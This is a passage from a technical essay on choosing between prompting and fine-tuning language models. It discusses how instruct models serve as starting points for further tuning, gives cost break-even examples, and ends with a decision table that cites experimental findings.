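These experiments suggest that whether to tune depends on what the examples are for. If they all show the same operation, such as sorting claims into types, training can make the model very good at it. If they state facts that users will ask about in many ways, such as the terms of a new policy, plain training may store them in a form that lets the model answer only some of the questions.

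### Instruct models as starting points

Even when a question is asked in the right direction, a tuned model can fail to answer it if the wording is unfamiliar. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained small base models on invented capitals, using only statements like "The capital of X is Y". The models could complete these statements for nearly every country. But when the prompt was "- Capital of X:", a model with 410 million weights gave the right answer 0.0% of the time, and training it four times as long didn't help.

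A second copy of the model first trained on other capitals written in five ways, including as questions and commands, and then received the same statements about the new countries. It answered "- Capital of X:" correctly for 97.7% of them, although that exact format had never appeared in its training. The earlier training also helped, though less, when the facts were about currencies (90.0%) or the capitals were wrong (63.9%).

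The facts were present in both copies. When the researchers replaced the failing model's internal state just before the answer with the state from a successful prompt, accuracy on the list format rose from zero to 96.3%. But the practice didn't help with every wording. For "X's capital is", accuracy rose only from 3.9% to 16.5%. The largest model in these experiments had about 1.5 billion weights, so bigger ones may need less practice.

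Instruction tuning provides practice of this kind on a large scale, so an instruct model should be a better starting point for further training than its base model. Early experiments support this. Wei and colleagues compared FLAN with its base model, LaMDA-PT, using soft prompts. In their experiment, a soft prompt was ten vectors placed before the input, and training adjusted only these vectors, not the model's weights. FLAN did better in every setting, often by more than 10% with only 32 training examples. As before, they held out the task clusters used for testing, so FLAN couldn't have gained from direct practice.

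Soft prompts aren't always a good choice, however. Liu and colleagues couldn't get reasonable accuracy with them on the smaller T0, where validation scores swung wildly during training. But they did find a related benefit from multitask training. T-Few's accuracy rose from 64.6% to 65.8% when the vectors it adjusts were first trained on T0's tuning data.

Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 and its Flan 2022 version, Flan-T5, on single tasks. Flan-T5 reached higher accuracy and needed fewer training steps, on tasks both inside and outside its instruction data. In a few cases, mostly with little training data, Flan-T5 without any further training beat the fine-tuned T5. Similarly, fine-tuning after meta-training gave the highest score in MetaICL.

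The developer's break-even figure of 460,000 queries includes only the savings from demonstrations that instruction tuning makes unnecessary, but every later user who fine-tunes the model may also save training steps. If an insurer needs 10 passes over its data instead of 40 (invented figures), its own tuning breaks even after 30 queries rather than 120.

All three of these instruct models had only supervised tuning. Current instruct models also go through later training stages, which can reduce variety and calibration further. This hardly matters for most classification and extraction tasks, but someone training a model to write fiction or estimate probabilities should also test the base model as a starting point.

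### Choosing a method

The table assumes the reader can choose between base and instruct models, except where the weights are unavailable. Some companies let customers tune a model without access to its weights. Mosbach and colleagues avoided GPT-3 because they couldn't tell what tuning method OpenAI's service used.

| Condition | Better choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No labelled examples | Prompt an instruct model | FLAN and T0 clearly beat their base models on most held-out tasks |
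| A few dozen labels | Try demonstrations first, then tune an instruct model if accuracy is too low | Mosbach and colleagues found similar accuracy on ordinary items; Liu and colleagues gained 5.5 points over T0 by tuning |
| Hundreds or thousands of labels for one stable task | Tune an instruct model | Ghosh and colleagues found near-perfect scores after tuning on 512 strings; long prompts can lose accuracy as they grow |
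| Many queries | Tune, unless one cached prompt can serve them all | Without caching, tuning on one task for 40 passes pays for itself after 120 queries |
| A task that keeps changing | Prompt | A new prompt needs no training, and tuning had no advantage on Ghosh and colleagues' altered languages |
| New facts that users will ask about in many ways | Put the facts in the prompt, or tune on them together with written-out inferences | Lampinen and colleagues found reversed facts nearly perfect in context and near zero after plain tuning |
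| Need for variety or calibrated probabilities | Prompt a base model, if it is accurate enough | Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found better calibration in all six base models; Karouzos and colleagues found more variety in Olmo 3's |
| No access to weights | Prompt, and test whether more demonstrations help | Agarwal and colleagues found large gains from long prompts, but also tasks where accuracy peaked and fell |
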